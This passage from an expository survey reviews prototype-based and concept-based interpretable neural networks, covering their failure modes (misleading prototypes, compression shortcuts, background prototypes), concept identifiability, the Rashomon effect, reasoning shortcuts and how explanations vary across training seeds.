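Chen and colleagues also prove that projection preserves confident predictions if it doesn't move the prototypes far. Under the theorem's assumptions, the score of the correct class falls by at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far they may move. No other class's score rises by more than this amount, so the prediction can't change if the correct class leads by at least twice this amount. With ten prototypes per class, the required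 lead is always more than 20 · log 2, or about 13.9, even if the prototypes barely move. This is an average of about 1.4 per prototype, so the theorem doesn't cover predictions where similar species have close scores.

Projection doesn't show why another patch is close to the prototype. *CaBRNet, An Open-Source Library For Developing And Evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues, 2024) identifies two assumptions behind prototype networks: that patches close together in latent space look alike, and that each latent patch corresponds to one small region of the image. Projection doesn't ensure that either assumption holds.

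If a prototype shows a round black head against pale water, another patch could be close to it because it is black, is round, or has a sharp edge between dark and light, and the picture doesn't show which. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to identify the reason by altering one visual characteristic of an image at a time, such as its hue, and measuring how far the similarity score fell. They found that some prototypes' pictures were misleading about what the network was matching.

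The rectangle can be misleading too. Each position in the 7 × 7 grid nominally covers 32 × 32 pixels, but the backbone computes its latent patch from a much larger area. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) compared the rectangles with a method that traces a similarity score back through the network to individual pixels. For one prototype of a red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, the rectangle showed the back of the head but the tracing method highlighted the beak, so someone who relied on the rectangle might have misidentified the part that the prototype represents.

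### Sharing prototypes among classes

ProtoPNet gives every class its own prototypes, so the number of prototypes grows with the number of classes. Two warbler species with yellow feathers, for example, each need their own prototype for those feathers. Three later designs share prototypes among classes.

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a binary decision tree, with one at each branching point. There, the network finds the image patch nearest to the prototype, at unsquared distance r, and sends a fraction e^(−r) of the image's weight down the right branch and the rest down the left. At distance 0.1, about 90 percent goes right, and at distance 2, about 14 percent does. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the prediction is the average of the leaves,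 weighted by how much of the image's weight reaches each one. After training, the tree can send each image down a single path without losing accuracy.

A tree with nine levels of branching starts with 511 prototypes. Pruning then removes branches whose leaves barely favour any species, which leaves about 200 prototypes on the bird data. A single path passes only about eight of them, so the explanation is short. But the path also relies on prototypes being absent. In one example, the network recognises a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object that a tree could identify a sparrow only from the absence of red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which many other species also lack. The prototypes near the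 top of the tree also have to separate many species at once, so they may have no clear connection to the species at the end of the path.

Rymarczyk and colleagues propose an alternative, ProtoPool, in which the 200 bird species share a pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has up to ten slots, and each slot starts with a probability of about 0.005 for every prototype in the pool. During training, the probabilities concentrate until each slot holds a single prototype. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of one species. In one trained network, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes related to yellow feathers, and each also has three of its own for details of the head and wings. Projection can use a patch from any species that shares the prototype.

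ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to discourage background prototypes. In ProtoPNet, a prototype of blue sky scores highly if the whole image is blue. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity over all positions from the maximum. If the similarity is 5 everywhere, the score is 0. In an example with striped wings, the maximum was 6.10 and the average 0.52, so the score stayed high at 5.58.

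Sharing prototypes can make them harder to understand. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer et al., 2023) illustrates this with clip-art pictures of two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A person would expect one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. But earlier methods train the network to assign the same prototypes to images of the same class, so it could put suns and dogs close together in latent space and use one prototype for both. It would classify every picture correctly, but the explanation "this dog looks like that sun" would make no sense to a person. Such combinations become more useful to the network as the number of prototypes it may use decreases.

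PIP-Net uses each channel of the feature map, meaning one number at every position, as a prototype instead of storing prototypes as separate lists of numbers. A softmax across the channels at each position ideally assigns each patch to just one prototype, and an additional loss term encourages the network to assign two altered versions of a patch to the same prototype. The network then takes each channel's maximum over positions and computes a weighted sum of these maxima for each class. Weights can't be negative, so an absent prototype never counts as evidence, and an image without any familiar parts scores near zero for every class. Training sets most weights to zero, which determines the number of prototypes. Because a prototype no longer corresponds to a particular training patch, people have to infer its meaning from its best-matching patches, as they do for SENN's concepts.

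Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues compared the designs on the bird data. They measured clarity by purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching test patches that contain the same annotated part, such as an eye or a wing. The purity scores are for a ResNet backbone, a widely used convolutional design from 2015, except in the last row, which uses the newer ConvNeXt.

| Network | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes used for one image | Accuracy | Purity |
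|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | 79.2% | 0.46 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | about 8 | 82.2% | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 85.5% | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 731 | 12 | 82.0% | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 495 | 10 | 84.3% | 0.93 |

The accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because the networks had different backbones and pretraining. Among the older designs, the two with about 200 prototypes are less pure than ProtoPNet with 2,000, as expected from the example of the sun and the dog. PIP-Net has fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet and higher purity. Replacing its ResNet backbone with ConvNeXt raised its purity from 0.65 to 0.93, so part of its best result comes from the backbone. Some meaningful prototypes also score low on purity. For example, one that responds to anything bright blue makes sense to people but doesn't match any single part of a bird.

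### When the network and the viewer disagree about similarity

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested the assumption that closeness in latent space means visual similarity. They argue that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if patches that are similar to the network are also similar to a person, and vice versa. They designed one experiment for each direction, both using ProtoPNets trained on CUB-200-2011 with three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19).

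The first experiment shows that the network can rate patches as similar when they look different to a person. The researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head, then searched for faint noise that would raise the prototype's similarity to another region, such as the stomach, and lower its similarity to the head. The noise affected only the relevant regions and could change no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. The network still identified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the stomach, in one case with a higher similarity than before.

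Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works on 200 correctly classified photographs. For every photograph, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to a different place, and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded on 99.5 percent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93 percent with ResNet-34. The rates would presumably be lower if all five had to move, but imperceptible noise could still make at least one explanation absurd for almost every photograph.

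The second experiment breaks the condition in the other direction by showing that the network can represent patches very differently even when they look the same to a person. It doesn't require a search for the right noise. The researchers chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs as JPEG files at 20 percent quality, which leaves faint artefacts. They trained the networks on this mixed dataset, then showed them compressed and original versions of the same test photographs. When they removed the compression from a photograph of one of the 100 species, the similarity score of its best-matching prototype dropped sharply. The scores shrank by different proportions, so different prototypes scored highest.

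The accuracies help explain why:

| Backbone | Ordinary training and test photographs | Half the species compressed in training and testing | Half compressed in training, none in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

Compression artefacts narrow the choice from 200 species to 100, which probably explains why the networks trained on the mixed dataset did better than the ordinary ones when the artefacts were present. Without them, accuracy fell to less than half, roughly as expected if the networks failed on most photographs of the 100 species. The artefacts were important evidence, but the explanations showed only heads and wings. Similar problems could arise in practice if training images come from several sources. If one hospital compresses its scans and treats most of the severe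 cases, a network might learn to use compression as a sign of severe disease while its explanation highlights a tumour.

Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and they tested countermeasures. Adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered images in the training data, cut the success rate of the first experiment from 99.5 to 34 percent with ResNet-18 and from 93 to 27 percent with ResNet-34. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 percent and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent, which few users would accept. To address the JPEG problem, they compressed each training image with a probability of one half, whatever its species. The similarity scores then changed much less erratically, although some of the problem remained. They report that this remedy also lowers accuracy, but the loss is small compared with ordinary training.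 Accuracy on original photographs was 76.32 percent with ResNet-18, 77.70 percent with ResNet-34 and 76.30 percent with VGG-19, so only ResNet-34 lost more than a tenth of a point. The larger drop, from above 80 percent, occurred mostly because the networks could no longer use compression as a clue to the species, which they should never have done.

The JPEG remedy works because the researchers knew which irrelevant feature to vary. A user who doesn't suspect that compression matters won't think to add compressed images to the training data, and won't discover the problem by looking at the prototypes.

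### Repeated and background prototypes

Even without noise or compression, a class's prototypes often don't form a useful list of its features. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on the bird photographs and on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 easily distinguished classes, where it reached accuracies of 75.9 and 97.0 percent, respectively. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a waterbird, showed its neck. The red-breasted merganser had two neck prototypes and two background prototypes, and some of the repeats came from the same training photograph. Of the ten prototypes for "snowmobile", three showed parts of skis and three showed background.

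It is hard to say which prototypes a network should learn from real photographs, so the researchers also rendered scenes of simple 3D shapes. In the easiest dataset, each of three classes contained two shapes that appeared in no other class, and the network had two prototypes per class. ProtoPNet learned two similar prototypes for each class, rather than one for each shape as a person would expect. One shape is enough to identify the class, so training does not push the network to learn the other. In a harder dataset where classes shared shapes, all the prototypes of one class showed background, but test accuracy was still high.

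Simple changes to an image also changed the explanations. After the researchers cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three closest prototypes belonged to other species. After they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the three was a background prototype from another species. ProtoTree kept the same path through the tree under the same kind of changes. The researchers suggest that its prototypes are further apart because there are fewer of them, but they haven't tested this. ProtoTree also had fewer repeated and background prototypes, although many prototypes on a path had little to do with the class. The path for "snowmobile", for example, looked more like an explanation for "airplane" until the last prototype, which showed snow.

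Chen and colleagues noticed background prototypes in their own networks and proposed pruning them after training. Their method removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from different classes, since these usually show background. It isn't designed to catch a background that is typical of one class, such as the kind of water usually found behind one species of duck. It also doesn't remove repeated prototypes that all match the right class.

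Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested the pruning method with a ResNet-50 backbone. On the bird data it removed only about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and the remaining ones overlapped with the background about as much as before. Average accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between their four runs. The shared prototypes of ProtoPool and PIP-Net covered more background than ProtoPNet's prototypes did, and ProtoPool's covered the most, despite its modified similarity score. Schlinge and colleagues explain that different species often appear in front of similar backgrounds, which makes background prototypes easy to share. All their networks were less accurate than in the original papers, and they acknowledge that their training setup was not optimal, so better training might reduce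 the overlap.

### Do newer backbones help?

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional backbones that were already several years old. Many recent image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use information from all the patches to represent each one. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on unlabeled images, and their features distinguish object parts well. If weak features caused the repeated prototypes, a better backbone should produce more varied ones.

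*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, a 2025 paper on learning more varied prototypes, compared several prototype networks with DINOv2 backbones. The original ProtoPNet still had poor diversity and often classified images by comparing mostly the same object part repeatedly. In EvalProtoPNet, a later variant, prototypes were about as distinct with a transformer as with a convolutional backbone. The paper's own method found more diverse prototypes using the same type of backbone. The features therefore contain enough information to tell the parts apart, and the problem is mainly how ProtoPNet learns its prototypes from them. This fits its loss, which a single good prototype per class satisfies whatever the backbone.

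Researchers still consider repetition an unsolved problem. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, lists the number and quality of prototypes among the field's open challenges. *Diverse by Design* (2026) tries to prevent repetition by building a one-to-one assignment of prototypes into the architecture, and adds training that accounts for which parts of the image belong to the foreground.

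## Why training does not settle which concepts are learned

Networks with very different concepts can have the same training loss, as with ProtoPNet's repeated prototypes. The random seed and other details of training then determine which concepts the network learns. Concepts are identifiable if the data and the training objective together determine them, up to changes that don't affect their meaning.

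### Reordering, rescaling and mixing

Some changes to the concepts are harmless. A network might swap the order of "closed loop" and "straight stroke", or measure loops on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and divide their relevance weight by ten. Each concept still contributes the same amount to the prediction, and anyone comparing two such networks can match up their concepts.

Mixing concepts together is a different matter. Suppose an image has concept values (1, 0.5) and relevance weights (2, 1). We can rotate the concept values by 45 degrees, which gives two new concepts:

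h₁′ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and h₂′ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

If we rotate the weights in the same way, the score doesn't change:

| | Concept values | Weights | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Rotated | 0.354 and 1.061 | 0.707 and 2.121 | 0.25 and 2.25 | 2.5 |

The score stays the same for every image, because rotating two lists of numbers by the same angle never changes the sum of their products. But the explanation changes. If the original concepts were "closed loop" and "straight stroke", the new ones are "loop minus stroke" and "loop plus stroke", which few people would find natural. The original first concept supplied 80 percent of the score, while the new first concept supplies 10 percent.

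Most of SENN's training loss is the same for both versions. The decoder can undo the rotation by computing h₁ = (h₁′ + h₂′)/√2 and h₂ = (h₂′ − h₁′)/√2, so it can reconstruct the image equally well. The robustness loss is also the same because it depends on the concepts and weights only through sums of products. Rotation preserves distances, so the Lipschitz estimate doesn't change either, and a network with blended concepts can have exactly the same measured input stability as one with clean concepts.

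A 45-degree rotation is one example of a more general result. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) prove that if we mix a network's features in any reversible linear way and then refit the final layer's weights, we get the same predictions as before.

A sparsity penalty can make training favour the original concepts over the rotated ones. Suppose each training image has original concept values of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the penalty is the sum of the absolute values. The penalty is then 1 for each image. After the rotation, the values are (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), and the penalty rises to 1.414 for each image.

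With other data, the same penalty is lower for the blends. If the original values are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the rotated ones are (0, 1.414) and (1.414, 0), and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.414. If the values are spread equally in every direction, the average penalty is the same at every angle. The network can also shrink the penalty without unmixing the concepts, by dividing all its concept values by 100 and multiplying its weights by 100. The clean version in the first example then still has the lower penalty, but by only 0.00414 per image instead of 0.414. Lachapelle and colleagues describe the same problem for penalties on the weights, and suggest normalising the features to fix their scale.

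### The impossibility theorem

A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers corresponds to one underlying factor in the data, such as the width or slant of a digit. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method using only unlabelled examples can guarantee this for arbitrary data.

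The theorem applies when two or more independent hidden factors z₁, …, z_d, with joint density p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), generate the data. In that case, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

The proof uses the rotation again, with some preparation so that it works for any distribution. For example, a digit might be wider than 84 percent of the others and have a median slant.

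1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives (0.84, 0.5).
2. Convert the percentiles to the corresponding values of a standard normal distribution, which gives (1, 0).
3. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.71, 0.71). Independent standard normal variables form a round cloud, so the distribution as a whole looks the same after the rotation.
4. Reverse the first two steps. The digit is now at the 76th percentile of both new factors.

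Each new factor mixes width and slant, but the new factors are independent of each other and have the same distributions as the old ones. Either pair could have produced the same set of images. A learning method is given only the images, so it returns the same representation whichever pair we consider the true one, and a representation that separates one pair has to mix the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinitely many examples.

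The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary data, whereas real images have structure, and a network's design might favour the solution that people find natural. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires such built-in preferences, suited to the data. The theorem doesn't cover networks trained with labels, such as SENN, but the rotation example shows that labels for a single task may not help, because the weights can rotate along with the concepts.

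Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to see how much this matters in practice. They used six methods, including the β-VAE that DiSENN relies on, and 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the choice of method and penalty strength explained 59 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting. They found no reliable way to identify the high-scoring models without labels for the true factors.

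### What makes concepts identifiable

Additional information can settle which concepts the network learns. The most direct kind is a label for each concept. If people have marked which images contain loops, a network that outputs "loop minus stroke" will get those labels wrong.

Weaker information can be enough to tell the original concepts from the rotated ones. Suppose we know that two images differ in only one factor, but not which one. In the original concepts, the values might go from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so one number changes. In the rotated concepts both numbers change, which shows that each concept blends the two factors. Interventions can provide such pairs. For example, a robot can photograph a scene, move one object, and photograph it again, so that only that object's position changes. Locatello and colleagues list interaction with the environment as a promising approach, along with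 grouped examples and the order of frames in a video.

Data from several environments can also help determine which concepts are learned. Suppose two independent features of medical scans vary equally at one hospital, while at another the first has four times the variance of the second. The rotated concepts are uncorrelated at the first hospital but have a correlation of 0.6 at the second. Requiring concepts to be uncorrelated at both hospitals rules out this rotation. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Rajendran and colleagues on identifying concepts from several environments without supervised labels.

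Lachapelle and colleagues prove a positive theorem for a network that learns many tasks at once. They assume that there is a set of true features, and that each task's labels depend on a weighted sum of only some of them. The network has one encoder for all tasks and separate weights for each task. Training minimises the prediction error under the restriction that no task may use more features than it really needs. The main conditions are:

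- No true feature is always a fixed linear combination of the others.
- The weights vary enough from task to task, including among tasks that use the same features.
- For every feature, the tasks that don't use it together cover all the other features.

Another technical condition is that the distribution of the labels determines the weighted sums behind it. Under these conditions, any encoder that solves the training problem recovers the true features up to reordering and rescaling.

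Suppose one task depends only on loops, with weights (2, 0), and another only on strokes, with weights (0, 1). With the rotated concepts, the weights become (1.414, 1.414) and (−0.707, 0.707). Each task then needs two concepts instead of one, which violates the restriction.

A single task gives much less protection. If its weights are (2, 1), we can choose a rotation that makes the first concept (2h₁ + h₂)/√5. This concept alone, with a weight of √5, gives the same score of 2.5 for our image. The explanation is as sparse as possible, but the concept is just the score divided by √5, so the explanation only restates that the image scores high for 0.

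Unlike many earlier results, the theorem allows the true features to be correlated. But it assumes infinitely many tasks, and applying the restriction requires knowing how many features each task needs (a variant requires only the average). Lachapelle and colleagues therefore replaced the restriction with a sparsity penalty on the weights. They tested it on images of simple 3D scenes, with tasks they had constructed to be sparse. For some penalty strengths, the network recovered the true features well, even when they were strongly correlated. They left open how to choose the penalty strength without knowing the true features. Accuracy on new data can't be used to choose it, because a network that mixes the true features can be equally accurate.

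### Equal accuracy, different explanations

Even if only one set of concepts achieves the lowest possible loss, many others may come so close that a finite dataset can't separate them. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his observation that "there is often a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same error rate. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss is within some tolerance ε of a good reference model's loss.

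Correlated concepts are a simple source of models that make similar predictions but weight the concepts differently. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are nearly equal in every image. The models 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 2h₂ then make nearly the same predictions. For an image with values of 0.90 and 0.88, their scores are 2.68 and 2.66. But h₁ is more important than h₂ in the first model and less important in the second. Accuracy depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't reveal this difference. Some tests of explanations don't reveal it either. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that comparing explanations with one fixed "correct" answer rewards the same explanation for every model in the set, even if the models weight the features differently.

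Even with concept labels, training does not settle which concepts a model relies on. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten concept bottleneck models together, with a loss term that rewarded differences between their concept predictions. A model counted as part of the Rashomon set if its loss was within 0.03 of the reference, or about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on both the concepts and the final answer. For photographs of animals, five of the models gave different reasons for the answer "beaver". One relied almost entirely on what beavers lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly. Another used chewing teeth and small size as positive evidence, and a third depended mostly on the absence of hands. The concept predictions in these explanations were all correct, but the models used different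 ones to reach the same answer.

Because Feng and colleagues deliberately searched for varied models, their result shows that equally good models with different explanations exist, but not how often ordinary retraining produces them. The choice between such models can still have practical consequences. Ten models predicted wavy hair from photographs of faces with similar accuracy, but a measure of their unfairness between age groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059.

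### Right answers from wrong concepts

In a neuro-symbolic model, a neural network predicts named concepts, and logical rules written by people turn them into an answer. The network may not learn the concepts that the rules name, such as "pedestrian". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model can take a reasoning shortcut, giving accurate answers that obey the rules while assigning the wrong meanings to its concepts. For example, if a car has to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a car whose network mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time, but its explanation, "there is a red light", will be false when it stops for a pedestrian. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network with a new rule that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road.

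A small example with handwritten digits shows how many shortcuts there can be. Suppose a network reads two digits separately, the rule adds them up, and the training data contains only two sums:

| Images | Correct reading | A shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5, labelled 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 3 and 2, labelled 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The shortcut reads every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4, and still gets both sums right. The network could read the 4 as any of the ten digits, as long as it reads the 5 as 9 minus that digit. It could also read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, as long as it reads the 2 as 5 minus that digit. This gives 10 × 6 = 60 possible readings, only one of which is correct.

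More varied sums reduce the number of shortcuts. If the data also contains two 4s with the label 8, the network has to read a 4 correctly, and therefore a 5 too. The standard version of the task, with all the digits and many different sums, provably has no shortcuts. Labels for individual digits can also remove shortcuts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image of each digit to show the network which concept is which when the sums do not settle it.

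Shortcuts can sometimes be detected before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the rules as constraints and search for every assignment of meanings that satisfies them. If two concepts can be swapped without breaking a rule, the task has a shortcut. A task with no such pair might still have one, because three or more concepts might be able to trade places in a cycle. The paper proves that the general problem is coNP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. The method also needs explicit rules and a list of the intended concepts, and a network such as SENN has neither.

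Bortolotti and colleagues extend the theory to networks that learn both the concepts and the final step. In their main example, the network predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. It can reduce each digit to "even" or "odd" and still be right every time, although it can no longer tell a 3 from a 7. Learning the final step makes the problem much worse, because an error in that step can cancel an error in the concepts. For a version with the digits 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts if people supply the final step, and about 100,000 if the network learns it.

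They say that a network has the "intended semantics" if its concepts match the true ones, up to reordering and a reversible relabelling of each concept's values, and its final step correctly undoes these changes. They prove a condition for identifiability, assuming that each input determines its true concepts, that these concepts determine the label, and that the network can't become more confident in its prediction by spreading probability over several combinations of concepts. Under these assumptions, ruling out the shortcuts that give every input a definite set of concepts also rules out the probabilistic ones, so every network that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics.

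SENN doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but Bortolotti and colleagues included it in their experiments to see whether the same pattern holds. They matched its concepts to the true digits as well as possible and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions:

| Task | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the sum | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Predict whether the sum is odd | 0.99 | 0.49 |

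SENN did slightly better on the labels of the second task, but its concepts were much worse. Several other networks predicted the labels by merging the digits into two groups. SENN kept the digits apart but still didn't give them the right meanings. Its decoder, which must reconstruct the input, may explain why it kept them apart, but Bortolotti and colleagues think its more flexible final step is the likelier reason.

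A shortcut can go unnoticed until the data changes. In another experiment, the training pairs included an odd digit followed by an even one, but never the reverse. A network can solve this task by coding odd as 1 and even as 0, then subtracting the second code from the first. An even-odd pair then gives −1, which never occurred in training. A concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels had a label score of 0.99 on the kinds of pairs seen in training and 0.01 on even-odd pairs.

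### Optimal graph networks with irrelevant explanations

Self-explaining graph networks have a similar problem. Azzolin and colleagues prove that explanations that merely encode the answer, like the green and violet nodes, are possible in a wide range of tasks. Their theorem assumes that each graph determines its label, that the part of the network that selects the explanation gives every node one of two scores, and that all graphs share a set of nodes with at least one for each class. Under these assumptions, for each of five published designs, there is a network that always gives one of the shared nodes as its explanation and still achieves the lowest possible expected loss on the whole data distribution.

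Since the theorem concerns the whole distribution, collecting more data of the same kind won't eliminate such solutions. Rewarding short explanations doesn't help either, because a one-node explanation is already as short as possible. Just as green and violet can swap roles, any shared node can stand for any class. Ten classes and ten shared nodes therefore allow 10! = 3,628,800 equally accurate versions with different explanations.

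The theorem proves only that these networks exist, so Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks in the normal way, without planting misleading explanations. To test an explanation, they kept it in place and deleted various parts of the rest of the graph. If the prediction ever changed, the explanation had left out something that mattered, and they rejected it. The table shows the average share of explanations they rejected for three designs, GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. They excluded two networks that failed to learn the task.

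| Data | GSAT | SMGNN | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 59.3% | 86.8% | 70.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 99.5% | – |
| Molecules | 64.5% | 75.2% | – |
| Sentences | 0.0% | 4.3% | 49.5% |

In seven of the ten cases, the test rejected about half or more of the explanations, and in the other three it rejected fewer than 5 percent. These rates don't apply to graph networks in general, because the researchers tuned the networks to give short explanations and in some cases restricted DIR to 1 percent of the nodes. The test can also reject a good explanation, because deleting parts of a graph may make it so unusual that the prediction changes for that reason alone. It can also miss misleading ones, since it covers only a limited number of deletions, and it detected only about half of those the researchers had planted in the coloured-node data.

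The individual explanations are clearer evidence of the problem. SMGNN highlighted background pixels in the digit images, and DIR highlighted punctuation and common function words in the sentences, although both networks were over 80 percent accurate on those tasks. GSAT correctly marked the digits. Its perfect result on the sentences is less impressive because it gave the entire sentence as the explanation, so nothing could be left out.

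## How much the concepts change when a model is retrained

Many different sets of concepts can fit the same data equally well, but researchers have to train a network at least twice to find out how much its concepts differ between ordinary training runs. Concepts are harder to compare than predictions because the two networks choose their predictions from the same list of labels but have no shared list of concepts. Concept 3 in one run might correspond to concept 7 in another, to a blend of two concepts, or to nothing.

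### Matching the concepts of two runs

The usual procedure starts with a similarity score for every pair of concepts, one from each run. For concepts that are single numbers, like SENN's, a natural choice is the correlation between their values on the same test images, which ignores differences in scale. Suppose two runs of a network with three concepts give these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
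|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The simplest way to match the concepts is to pick the best remaining pair each time. That pairs A1 with B1 (0.9), then A3 with B3 (0.4), and leaves A2 with B2 (0.2), for a total of 1.5. But B1 is the only good match for A2, and A1 also matches well with B2. Pairing A1 with B2 (0.8), A2 with B1 (0.85) and A3 with B3 (0.4) gives 2.05, the highest total possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all, which matters because even twelve concepts allow 479 million assignments.

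A researcher can summarize the best assignment by its mean similarity, which is 0.68 here, or by the share of concepts found again, meaning those at least as similar to their partner as some threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, that share is two thirds. Picking the best pair first would have given a mean of 0.5 and a share of one third, so a poor matching can make two runs look less alike than they are.

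A faster rule matches each concept to the most similar one in the other run, even if another concept has the same match. In the example, this rule also finds two of the three concepts again, but A1 and A2 share B1. If the 0.8 were 0.3, B1 would be the only concept in run B that resembles A1. The faster rule would still find both A1 and A2 again, while the best one-to-one assignment would find only one of them, because run B has a single concept where run A had two. This matters for networks like ProtoPNet, which often learns repeated prototypes. If five prototypes of a species all show its neck, one neck prototype in another run is enough for all five to count as found again.

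High similarity doesn't rule out blending. Suppose two concepts, "loop" and "stroke", are uncorrelated and vary equally. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives "loop minus stroke" and "loop plus stroke". Each blend can be matched to a different original with a correlation of 0.71, so a threshold of 0.7 would count both originals as found again. The scores also need a baseline, because matching selects the most similar pairs. Even unrelated concepts will tend to get positive scores, and these chance scores rise with the number of concepts to choose from.

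### Comparing explanations of the same input

Researchers can avoid matching by comparing what two networks highlight in the same input. This works well for graph networks because the edges of a graph stay the same from run to run. If one run marks six bonds of a molecule, and another marks four of those and two others, the runs differ on four bonds. This count is called the structural Hamming distance.

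Post-hoc explanations also change with the random seed. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) compares the six top-ranked edges across five runs of two post-hoc explainers on the Tree-Grid dataset. The average distance was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer, where 0 means every run chose the same six edges. Adding a loss term that aligns internal representations reduced these distances to 2.13 and 0.13.

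Comparing explanations and matching concepts can lead to different conclusions about whether two networks differ. If the networks learn the same concepts but weight them differently, their concepts will match although their explanations can differ. Two graph networks might also give the same explanation, by marking the same edges, but respond to different properties of those edges.

### Graph networks trained from ten seeds

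The most direct evidence on self-explaining networks comes from the 2025 study of redundancy by Tai and colleagues. They tested several graph network designs on four datasets, one of artificial graphs (BA-2MOTIFS) and three of molecules (MUTAGENICITY, BENZENE and 3MR). For each design and dataset, they trained ten networks from different seeds and compared the networks' explanations using the structural Hamming distance. They found that explanations could vary significantly even though the training data stayed the same.

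The later paper on self-inconsistency by Tai and colleagues reuses these trained networks, and its results indicate how large the differences are. The table shows the mean and spread over the ten seeds for MUTAGENICITY. An average edge score of 100 percent would mean that a network marked every edge as fully important. The last column shows the chance that a random edge in the annotated explanation scores higher than a random edge outside it, which measures how well the scores separate the two groups.

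| Network | Accuracy | Average edge score | Annotated edges ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 93.0 ± 0.8% | 89 ± 9% | 91.7 ± 6.0% |
| CAL | 91.2 ± 1.4% | 73 ± 15% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| SMGNN | 89.5 ± 1.0% | 20 ± 5% | 98.1 ± 0.4% |
| GSAT | 92.4 ± 1.0% | 44 ± 6% | 99.0 ± 0.3% |

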